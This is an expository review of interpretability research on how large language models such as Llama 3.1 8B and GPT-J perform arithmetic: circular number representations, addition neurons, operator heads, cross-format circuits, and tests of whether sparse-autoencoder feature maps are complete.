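The numbering of weekdays is less clear. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5, but steering gave the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The team can't explain how the model numbers the days.

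The researchers trained circular probes only on sums, then used them to steer the model on the other tasks. To make the model answer as if the sum were 6, they set each circle to the angle for 6. On average, this moved the predictions to the intended month, weekday, hour or number, so the tasks share these directions. But results varied between individual questions, and the intervention largely failed on "three months after January". It also required enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where many of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

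### Twenty-eight neurons

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18, mentioned earlier, are those whose output vectors lie largely within the directions that carry the sum. The table gives the model's accuracy after different interventions on these neurons, for intervals of up to one full cycle:

| Task | No change | All others in layer 18 set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
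|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |

These 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18's MLP contributes to addition. They aren't the whole mechanism, because the experiments left all the other layers intact. When only these neurons were left in that MLP, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

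*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found many of the same neurons without looking for circles. It ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their influence on the answer. The top 40 for each task included 17 of the 28 addition neurons, 13 of the 16 month neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group has a response that repeats whenever the sum increases by five, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. The planes of different groups are at right angles to each other, so the groups hardly interfere. Within a group, each neuron adds a vector in the plane, with a length that depends on the prompt. These vectors add up to one that points roughly to the angle of the right answer, even if no single neuron's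 vector does.

Some neurons also use their gates much as the angle-addition formulas would require. In questions about hours, one reading of neuron 8887 responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the other responds to intervals that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11 hours. By the team's criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split their inputs this way for hours, but none do for prompts of the form "a+b=", because both readings respond to both numbers. This doesn't rule out the formulas. If both readings are cos x + cos y, their product contains 2 cos x cos y, along with squares that other neurons would have to cancel. But nobody has yet shown that the neurons combine in exactly this way on ordinary sums.

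### Two sums on six circles

The researchers illustrate the mechanism with "four hours after 18:00", or 18+4=22. Here is the same calculation for 36+59=95, with a remainder for each period:

| Period | 18+4 | Angle of 22 | 36+59 | Angle of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0+0 = 0 | 0° | 0+1 = 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 3+4 = 7, leaves 2 | 144° | 1+4 = 5, leaves 0 | 0° |
| 10 | 8+4 = 12, leaves 2 | 72° | 6+9 = 15, leaves 5 | 180° |
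| 20 | 18+4 = 22, leaves 2 | 36° | 16+19 = 35, leaves 15 | 270° |
| 50 | 18+4 = 22 | 158.4° | 36+9 = 45 | 324° |
| 100 | 18+4 = 22 | 79.2° | 36+59 = 95 | 342° |

The groups don't have to exchange a carry. The period-10 circle loses the ten in 6+9=15, but the longer circles include it automatically.

To identify 95 from the period-100 circle alone, the model would have to read it to within 1.8°. As with 37 earlier, the shorter periods let it read the circle much less precisely. Period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and period 5 shows that it ends in 0 or 5, so it ends in 5. The model then only has to tell 5 from 15 on the period-20 circle, where they are 180° apart. Reading 15 there leaves 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95, which are 72° apart on the period-100 circle. Every reading can be off by almost 36° without changing the answer.

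The score formula gives a similar result, and it predicts what happens when one circle is missing. These are the values of S for a wrong answer, assuming that all circles are equally strong:

| Distance from the right answer | All six circles | Without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

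With all six circles, every wrong answer below 100 scores at least 2.5 points lower than the correct answer, 95. Without the period-2 circle, the neighbours 94 and 96 score less than one point lower. This fits the earlier experiment in which switching off the two parity neurons moved probability to neighbouring answers.

### Rotation or partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues describe periodic features as only one part of the bag of heuristics that language models use for arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

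Much of the difference between the rule-based and circular accounts disappears at the level of single neurons, because a neuron in a circular adder can look like it follows a simple rule. A neuron that is active on even sums follows the rule "the sum is even" and is also a period-2 component. If a period-100 wave peaks at 95, a neuron that is active when the wave is above 0.9 of its peak responds to sums from 88 to 102, which looks like a range rule. Remainder rules are periodic by definition.

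Even rules about specific pairs of digits can be parts of a rotation. Suppose one neuron pair supplies cos x cos y on the period-10 circle and another supplies −sin x sin y:

| Ones digits | cos x cos y | −sin x sin y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1 |
| 6+9 | −0.65 | −0.35 | −1 |
| 7+8 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −1 |

All three sums end in 5, and the total is the same for all of them. Viewed alone, though, the first pair responds strongly to 5+0 and hardly at all to 7+8, so its operand grid would suggest a rule that covers only some sums ending in 5. This happens because cos x cos y equals ½cos(x+y) + ½cos(x−y), which depends on the difference as well as the sum. The other product cancels the part that depends on the difference, but operand grids for individual neurons can't show this.

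The accounts still make different predictions about how neurons fit together:

| Question | If the model rotates circles | If it combines separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do neurons with the same period write to one shared plane? | yes | not necessarily |
| Does a neuron for answers near 95 also favour answers near 195? | yes, if its period is 100 or a divisor of 100 | no |
| Can other remainders matter, such as after division by 8? | not with these six periods | yes |
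| Does the model treat even+even and odd+odd alike? | yes, since both sums are even | not necessarily |

The shared planes in layer 18 are the best evidence for rotation, because there would be no reason to expect them if the model used a loose collection of rules. The search by Arora and colleagues also supports rotation, since they found strong dedicated neurons only for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

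Other neurons fit separate rules better than they fit periodic waves. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, whereas a wave with period 100 would promote 155 as much as 255. Another neuron in that model responds to differences divisible by 8. The two parity neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B also don't follow a pure period-2 wave. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. The other responds to even+even but not to odd+odd, although both sums are even.

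These examples suggest that different layers do different parts of the addition. The groups that build circles are in layer 18, while neuron 9208 is in the last layer, just before the model outputs a token. Results from GPT-J give this some support, since its late neurons take their input from the sum's circles and promote tokens with similar periods. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple waves describe these outputs poorly. They fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear step, while Nikankin and colleagues matched rules to the activations after it. A threshold can turn a smooth wave into something like an on-or-off rule, so both descriptions could be right for the same neuron.

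Yan's review of the debate counts the waves found by Zhou and colleagues as evidence for heuristics, although Kantamneni and Tegmark based their algorithm on the same kind of wave. A more useful test than sorting neurons would be to move the first number half a step around the period-10 circle, from 6 to 6.5, and measure the sum's angle on its circle after layer 18. If the model adds by rotation, the sum's angle should also move half a step, from 180° to 198°. If it uses separate rules for pairs of digits, the angle should stay near 180° and then jump to 216°, much as Llama 3.1 8B's predictions jumped from one weekday to the next.

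## How the operator is represented

A model has to output 95 for 59+36= and 23 for 59−36=. The two prompts differ only in the operator token, so information from that token must change what later layers do with the numbers. This is also true of a model that represents numbers as angles on circles and adds them by adding the angles. On the circle with period 10, adding the angles of 9 and 6 gives the angle of 5 (180°), while subtracting them gives the angle of 3 (108°).

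### What a "plus feature" could be

The label "plus" could fit three kinds of feature:

- A *symbol feature* represents the character "+". It is active at that token, though an attention head may copy it to later positions.
- An *operation signal* represents the instruction to add. It is active at the end of the prompt, whatever the numbers are and however the prompt expresses addition.
- *Addition machinery* helps to work out sums and has no role in other operations. It depends on the numbers as well, as a neuron for sums ending in 5 does.

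The obvious test is to swap the operator and keep the numbers, but all three kinds could be active on 59+36= and silent on 59−36=. A researcher needs other prompts to separate them:

| Prompt | Symbol feature for + | Signal to add | Machinery for sums ending in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59+36= | active | active | active |
| 59+31= | active | active | silent |
| 59−34= (25) | silent | silent | silent |
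| 59 plus 36 is | silent | active | active |
| The spelled-out form of 59+36 is | active | silent | silent |
| a C++ compiler | active | silent | silent |

If the machinery is active on 59−34= as well, it tracks answers ending in 5 and isn't specific to addition.

Code provides especially close pairs. In Python, 59+36 is a sum, but "59"+"36" joins two pieces of text into 5936. The expression sum([59, 36]) adds without a plus sign. Ordinary sentences can also call for addition without any word for it. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA2-7B the text "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", and the model continued it with an 8. For a minus feature, the controls should include date ranges such as 1939-1945 and negative numbers such as −36.

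### How the operator's information reaches the end of the prompt

Early evidence on this route comes from GPT-J. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activations between pairs of questions with the same numbers but different operators, such as questions asking for the sum and the product of 11 and 7. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at one token at a time. The effects were large in early MLPs at the operator's token, and in attention blocks and middle-to-late MLPs at the last token. Information about the numbers takes much the same route.

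The team also measured the effect of changing the numbers, separately for each operator. The last token's MLPs had their largest effect around layers 19 and 20 for all four operators. The operations therefore occur at a similar depth in the model, but they could use different neurons there.

The late effect of swapping the operator is also ambiguous. The swap usually changes the answer (11+7 is 18, but 11×7 is 77), so an MLP that carries only the answer would show an effect too. When swapping the numbers, Stolfo and colleagues controlled for this by using pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) then fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. This control is hard to apply to operators while keeping the numbers fixed, because a+b equals a×b only when a and b are both 0 or both 2. One could instead compare 59+0= with 59−0=.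 Both answers are 59, so any difference at the "=" sign must concern the operator.

**Heads that attend to operators.** Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads in LLaMA2-7B one at a time, using prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and versions in which "nothing" replaced "plus". Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect on the right answer's score. Among these, heads 12.22 (layer 12, head 22) and 13.11 attended mostly to the numbers, while heads 11.8 and 14.2 attended mostly to the operator, whether it was a symbol or a word like "minus" or "times".

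The two operator heads also attended to "^" and "power" in prompts about exponents, and head 11.8 attended to a percent sign in a word problem. They therefore seem to carry information about operators in general rather than detect a single operator. However, replacing "plus" with "nothing" removes the whole calculation, so the experiment can't show whether a head carries the difference between plus and minus or something that every calculation needs.

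**An addition head?** Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, set each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama-7B to zero in turn. For 976 of them, average accuracy fell by 2% or less. These are the accuracies on two-digit problems for the four heads with the largest effects on a single operation:

| Head set to zero | + | − | × | ÷ |
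|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| 17.22 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| 14.19 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| 15.9 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| 16.1 | 91.6% | 79.1% | 56.9% | 47.1% |

Head 14.19 looks like a division head. Head 17.22 looks like an addition head, but it may be less specific than the table suggests. The table's fall from 94.4% to 72.3% is a relative drop of 23%, whereas elsewhere the paper puts this head's effect on two-digit subtraction at 52.6%, almost as large as its effect on addition.

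There is also little sign that head 17.22 carries the operator. Setting it to zero on "3+5=" reduced the activation of a neuron in layer 28 from 6.21 to 0.95. The tokens this neuron promotes most include "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit" and "acht", so the neuron represents the answer. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the head stores one-digit sums, since removing it hurt performance on one-, two- and three-digit problems by similar amounts.

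Later work gave attention heads a smaller role. In Llama 3 8B, the three heads that Nikankin and colleagues found to matter for all four operations only copy information to the "=" sign, and MLP neurons do the calculation. The head that copies the operator is in layer 2 and those that copy the numbers are in layers 15 and 16, so the "=" position seems to have information about the operator many layers before it has most of the information about the numbers. This shows that a head can matter a great deal for addition without being specific to it. It doesn't prove that Yu and Ananiadou misread their head, because they studied a different model, Llama-7B, which uses one token per digit.

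The smallest sets of heads that kept each operation working in Llama 3 8B also overlap. Addition and subtraction need six heads each and share four. All six subtraction heads are among the 20 for multiplication. Twelve of the multiplication heads appear in no other set, compared with one addition head and no subtraction or division heads.

None of these experiments isolates a direction that makes the model subtract, but the gap between layers 2 and 15 suggests a way to look for one. A researcher could copy the layer 10 activations at "=" from 80−12= into 59+36=. The answer should change from 95 to 23 if the activations carry only the operation, or move towards 68 if they already carry the answer to 80−12. The researcher could then use distributed alignment search to look for a small set of directions with the same effect.

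### How many neurons the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the 3,200 neurons they kept for each operator in Llama 3 8B are unique to that operator. The figure seems to come from their measure of overlap between two operators, which is the number of neurons kept for both divided by the number kept for at least one. This overlap averages 54% across pairs of operators.

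But the operators have much more in common than "45% unique" suggests. A ratio of 54% means that two operators share about 70% of their neurons. If both lists have 3,200 neurons and 2,240 are on both, then 4,160 are on at least one, and 2,240/4,160 is 0.54. Two random lists would share only about 1.4%. So about 30% of an operator's neurons are missing from another operator's list, and the proportion missing from all three other lists can hardly be larger.

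Two operations may use the same neuron differently. A neuron that is active when the first number is even could help with any operation, but other neurons can help with only one. The neuron in layer 30 that promotes 0 when both numbers are the same helps with 36−36 but would push the model towards a wrong answer on 36+36. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules separately for each operator, so a shared neuron may follow different rules in addition and subtraction.

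**Switching from addition to subtraction.** A little mathematics shows why the model may need some separate neurons. Suppose an ungated neuron reads the two numbers and the operator separately. Its total before the threshold is

g(a) + h(b) + k(operator)

Changing the operator adds a constant to the neuron's input or removes one. This can switch the neuron off, but it can't reverse the effect of the second operand, b. A larger b makes a sum larger and a difference smaller, so the same neuron can't track the size of the answer in both operations. The model could use separate neurons for addition and subtraction and switch on the right ones, or an earlier step could reverse the sign of b when the operator is minus.

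Reversing the sign is fairly simple on a circle, because −b is the mirror image of b across the horizontal axis. The cosine stays the same and the sine changes sign. With period 10, this turns a 6 into a 4, so the last digit of 59−36 comes from 9+4=13, which ends in 3. The formulas for subtracting angles are

cos(x−y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y

sin(x−y) = sin x cos y − cos x sin y

The formulas for subtraction have the same two products containing cos y as the formulas for addition, but the two containing sin y have the opposite sign. Neurons that supply the cos y products could serve both operations, while those that supply the sin y products would need to depend on the operator. A model that rotates circles should therefore show a large but incomplete overlap between the neurons it uses for addition and subtraction, but so should a model that uses a loose collection of rules.

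Comparing 59−36= with 59+64= could help show whether a model subtracts by mirroring the second number or has separate machinery for subtraction. The answers, 23 and 123, are at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. If the model mirrors the second number, neurons that read the mirrored circles should respond alike to both prompts, which there is no reason to expect if the machinery is separate. In GPT-J, both operations seem to share at least the representation of the first number, since Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix worked nearly as well for a−23 as for a+b.

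### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons matter when a problem is written in a different form. They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models each calculation in bare symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. The answer was a single token in every format.

A probe for the answer first passed 50% accuracy at the same layer in all three formats, which was layer 19 in Llama 3 8B. The team then ranked neurons from layer 16 onwards, separately for each operator and format. They used a gradient-based estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each candidate to narrow these to 200 per layer. The neurons on all three formats' lists form the shared set, which for addition in Llama 3 8B has 784 neurons, about a quarter of each list. Three unrelated lists of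 this length would share less than one neuron on average.

The shared neurons also affect the answer. When the team replaced all other neurons in these layers with their averages, addition and subtraction kept nearly all of their faithfulness if the lists of shared neurons were long enough (100 to 500 per layer). Multiplication and division recovered more slowly as the lists grew. Removing the shared neurons did rapid damage, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These experiments left all attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

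Models sometimes solve a problem in one format and fail in another. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. For such cases, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when the failed problem was in symbols, along with how often a shared neuron matched the same types of rule in all three formats:

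| Operator | Wrong answers corrected | Same rule types in all formats | Same by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | over 97% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| − | over 97% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| × | 80–85% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| ÷ | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from differences in how active the shared neurons are, not from the use of different circuits. The results fit this conclusion. But these neurons are in the layers where the answer becomes readable, so copying their activations from a correct run may fix the failures simply by copying the answer. The experiment does show that the late layers can use the same activity in every format, but not why the neurons were in the wrong state.

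The evidence that each neuron does the same job in every format is also weaker than the evidence that the same neurons matter in every format. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons matched exactly the same rule types in all three formats. This criterion is strict because a neuron can match several types, and the average overlap between two formats was 0.75. But the types are broad, so a neuron would count as consistent even if it tracked the answer's remainder after division by 3 in symbols and by 8 in code.

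An older comparison by Stolfo and colleagues points in the same direction. They ranked the 4,096 output coordinates of one MLP layer in GPT-J by their effect on the answer. The top 400 for problems with numerals and for problems with number words overlapped by 50%, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. The overlap with a task in which the model only had to retrieve a number from the prompt was 22 to 23%. (These coordinates are positions in the layer's output vector, not hidden units, so they are less natural candidates for features.)

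If the same late neurons handle addition written with "+", in code and in word problems, the model must have converted these formats into something similar before those neurons. Naganna and colleagues studied only the last token from layer 16 onwards, so their experiments don't show where the conversion happens. They also compared formats within each operator but didn't compare the operators with each other.

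### Reading an expression without calculating it

A symbol feature for "+" should be active even when the model doesn't have to add. The closest test of this is *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), which compares circuits for ten tasks in five models. Some tasks require calculation, such as evaluating 2×12+3 when it is written in symbols or in words. Another asks the model to write the same expression in words ("two times twelve plus three"), and others are purely linguistic, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

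Here a circuit is a set of connections between heads and MLPs, and in the main experiments it contains the top 2.5% of all connections. To test one task's circuit on another task, the team kept its connections intact and gave all the others the activity from a different prompt for the second task. A score of 1 means that the model prefers the right answer as strongly as usual, and 0 means that the preference is no better than on the other prompt. These are the scores on arithmetic in symbols:

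| Circuit found for | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic in symbols | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| arithmetic in words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| writing an expression in words | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| finding which part to calculate first | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| matching verbs to subjects | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| choosing "he" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| naming a category (roses are flowers) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

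The circuits for arithmetic in symbols and in words are nearly interchangeable in the two larger models, which agrees with Naganna and colleagues' results for neurons. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate. The clearest evidence is that the circuit for arithmetic in symbols scores 0.07 or less on the three linguistic tasks in the table, apart from 0.25 on verbs in Llama.

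The separation between the arithmetic circuit and the circuits for other tasks is only partial. In Llama, the circuit for naming categories preserves more than half as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit does. Some connections may be useful for almost any task. The arithmetic circuit also recovers only 0.58 of the full effect, so it leaves out much of what the model uses. The team repeated the analysis in Qwen3-8B, using the smallest circuit for each task that reached a score of 0.85. The separation was clearer there, and the circuits for writing expressions in words contributed less to arithmetic.

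The writing task provides limited evidence about operators because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer when they searched for the circuits. For "two times twelve plus three", that token is "two", which the model can produce without reading an operator. They later scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B and got broadly similar results, but they didn't search for new circuits. A better test of a symbol feature would be to give the model "The spelled-out form of 13+4 is thirteen" and compare the scores of "plus" and "minus" as the next word.

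The task of identifying which part of an expression to calculate first depends on the operators. Its prompts come in pairs like 6+2×5 and 6×2+5, which have the same numbers in the same order, but the correct answers begin with 2 and 6 respectively. The circuit for this task contributed little to arithmetic, particularly in Gemma, so models may not work out the order of operations in a separate step before they calculate. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.43 on the ordering task, but the verb, pronoun and category circuits scored 0.40 to 0.41, so this score isn't evidence of a shared mechanism for operators.

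### Multiplication and division

The evidence on operators is weaker than the evidence on digits. Researchers have found some digit features with several methods and then used them to change an answer by a predicted amount. Most operator studies show which heads and neurons matter, but don't isolate the property they represent. The arithmetic circuits of Kisako and colleagues don't separate the operators, since the problems they used mix addition, subtraction and multiplication.

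Multiplication and division are the least understood operations. Yu and Ananiadou found no single head that mattered much for multiplication; disabling the most important one, head 20.18, reduced two-digit accuracy by only 11.2%. Zhang and colleagues found more important heads for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. The calculation may therefore be spread across more heads. However, the original Llama-7B got little more than half of these problems right, and such weak performance could also make the important parts harder to find.

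The need for single-token answers also limits the evidence on multiplication, because the product has to be below 1,000 in the Llama 3 models. Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 suitable multiplications. Llama 3 8B solved 1,899 of them when they were written in symbols, compared with at least 20,000 problems for each of the other operators. A model might recall such small products from memory, which wouldn't work for larger numbers. Circular representations of numbers also help less with multiplication, because multiplying a number by 3 triples its angle, and each multiplier would need a different transformation.

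Division has a different problem because many calculations share the same answer. The studies of Llama 3 use whole-number division, in which 45÷4 is 11. If both numbers are drawn at random from the same range, half of the answers are 0 because the second number is larger, and another quarter are 1. A model could get most of these right by comparing the sizes of the numbers. Naganna and colleagues chose their problems to make the answers as varied as possible, but still found only about 96 different quotients in the symbolic format. Of the 768 neurons in their shared set for division, 424 matched at least one type of rule, compared with all 733 for multiplication. Kisako and colleagues left division out.

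## How to check a map of features for completeness

A researcher who has found and tested thirty digit features in Llama 3.1 8B still doesn't know how many she has missed. Her map could be complete in two senses. It could have a feature for every property on a list of expected ones, or its features could account for what the model does when it calculates. A map can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If the list contains only the ten digits, a map with a feature for each digit passes the first check, but it fails the second if the model also needs features for rough size. Features for parity and for remainders after division by 5 could account for the last digit of every answer the model gives, even though none of them is a feature for 7.

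### A table of expected features

For digits, the list is easy to write down. There are ten digit values, three places (hundreds, tens and ones) and three roles (first operand, second operand and answer), which makes 90 cells. Each sum of three-digit numbers should activate features in nine of them. For 147+255=402, these are:

| Role | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| first operand | 1 | 4 | 7 |
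| second operand | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| answer | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A researcher checking the map needs a separate table for each written format, because a feature that works for numerals may not work for number words or code. Operators need a smaller table, with a symbol feature and an operation signal for each of +, −, × and ÷. It helps to take all the digit measurements at the "=" sign, because at a number's own token, one feature could represent a 7 in either operand, and the answer isn't available yet.

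To score a cell, she needs to know how often a feature is active when it should be, and how often it is active when it shouldn't. Here is an invented example. Of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, 100 end in 7. A feature is active on 90 of these and on 30 of the other 900. Its *recall*, the share of numbers ending in 7 on which it is active, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its *precision*, the share of its activations that are on numbers ending in 7, is 90/120 = 0.75. The F₁ score combines the two:

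F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.82. The score of a cell is the F₁ of the best feature for it.

Precision depends on how common a property is among the test prompts, and some properties are much rarer than others. If the prompts are all the sums of two numbers whose answer is at most 999, the answer has a 9 in the hundreds place in 19% of them, but the first operand has a 9 there in only 1%. Suppose a feature for that 9 in the first operand is as good as the one above, active on 90% of the right cases and on one in thirty of the others. In 1,000 random sums, it would be active on 9 right cases and 33 wrong ones, so its precision would be 0.21. The precision of different cells can be compared only if each property is equally common in the prompts that test it.

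With tens of thousands of features, some will score well by luck. A researcher should therefore pick the best feature for each cell of the map on one half of the prompts and score it on the other half. A cell with no matching feature will still score above zero, because a feature that is active on every number has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 for any last digit, which gives an F₁ of 0.18.

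### What an empty cell means

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored dictionaries in this way for small models trained on chess and Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but the researchers can work out the board after every move, so they can list properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 of them. *Coverage* is the average of the best F₁ for each property. The team also tried to reconstruct the whole board, by predicting a property whenever any feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for it was active. These were the best scores:

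| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder features | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| the same, for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) applies the measure to 192 properties of the Othello board, three possible states for each of 64 squares.

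The probes show that the chess model represents nearly all of the listed properties, so the coverage of 0.48 is mostly a shortcoming of the dictionaries. Since reconstruction did much better than coverage, several narrow features must often share a property between them. The same could happen with digits. If a dictionary had one feature for 7, another for 17, another for 27 and so on, each would have an F₁ of only 0.02 for "ends in 7", but together they would be perfect. Periodic features could produce a different kind of sharing. A feature for numbers ending in 2 or 7 scores 0.67 and a feature for odd numbers scores 0.33, but both are active only if the number ends in 7. So each cell needs three scores:

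| Best single feature | Best small combination | Linear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | the map has this feature |
| low | high | high | several features share the property |
| low | low | high | the map has a gap |
| low | low | low | the model doesn't represent the property here, or not in a way a linear probe can read |

High scores also need a check. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to a control from the chess experiments. Board reconstruction scored 0.52 at the first layer, where probes found little information about the board. When the researchers ignored pieces that were still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. In an addition problem, one can usually guess the hundreds digit of the answer from the hundreds digits of the operands. So a better test of a feature for that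 digit uses pairs such as 147+255=402 and 147+245=392, where the operands have the same hundreds digits but the answers don't.

### How common a property has to be

General-purpose dictionaries probably have many empty cells, because written sums are rare in ordinary text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied the effect of rarity in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

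The team then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often their names occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. In all four categories, common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of features that are ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the two a concept has to be common in to get a feature.

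If the same rule held for a *Llama Scope* dictionary with 32,768 features, a property would have to occur about once in 33,000 tokens to get a feature. Numbers ending in 7 are surely more common than that. Sums whose first operand has a 7 in the hundreds place probably aren't, so their cell in the map may be empty even if the model represents the property clearly. One remedy is to train the dictionary on sums. For operators, Templeton and colleagues found a promising feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When they forced it to be active on code without addition, the model continued as if the code added numbers.

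A map can contain information about a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

Later work has shown that smaller dictionaries miss information that larger ones capture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. If an added feature duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary, the reconstruction gets worse because that information is counted twice. Features unlike anything in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7) mostly improved the reconstruction, so they supplied information it had lacked. The team doubts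 that making dictionaries larger will eventually produce one complete list of features.

A dictionary's size may not be the only reason it misses features. Michaud and colleagues suggest that dictionaries could also miss structure because some features are extremely rare or because the method makes wrong assumptions about how models represent things. Training the autoencoder on more sums would help with rare features, but it wouldn't help if the autoencoder handles circular features badly.

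### Whether the mapped features account for the answers

The other kind of completeness doesn't depend on a list. Let x be the model's activity at some layer and token, and let u be the part that the mapped features supply (each feature's activation times its direction, added up). Let x̄ and ū be the averages of x and u over arithmetic prompts. The researcher can then run four tests:

| Test | What she does | Result for a complete map |
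|---|---|---|
| removal | replaces x with x − u + ū | the model can no longer calculate |
| keep-only | replaces x with x̄ + u − ū | the model calculates as well as before |
| unexplained variance | divides the average of ‖(x − x̄) − (u − ū)‖² by the average of ‖x − x̄‖² | close to 0 |
| replacement | replaces the layer's activity with the whole dictionary's reconstruction | the predictions hardly change |

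The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B do fairly well on both removal and keep-only tests within their own MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping only them in that MLP cut it to 86%. The faithfulness score for Llama 3 8B's arithmetic circuit also came from a keep-only test.

The replacement test uses every feature in the dictionary, whether or not anyone has labelled it. If the model can't add with all of them in place, the researcher can hardly expect it to add with the few on her map. A common measure of the change is the *KL divergence*,

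D = Σ P(t) × log(P(t)/P\*(t))

where P(t) is the probability of token *t* in the original model, P\*(t) is its probability after the replacement, and the sum runs over all tokens. It can detect damage that accuracy misses. If the probability of 95 falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still answers 95, but D is about 0.46 (counting all other tokens as one).

Unexplained variance is the easiest of the four to compute and the least informative. If the last digit of the answer caused only 1% of the variance at the "=" sign, a dictionary could explain 99% and miss that digit. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Dictionaries of the right size explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. They also describe a dictionary that used 593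 features on one direction with a large variance, although disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output.

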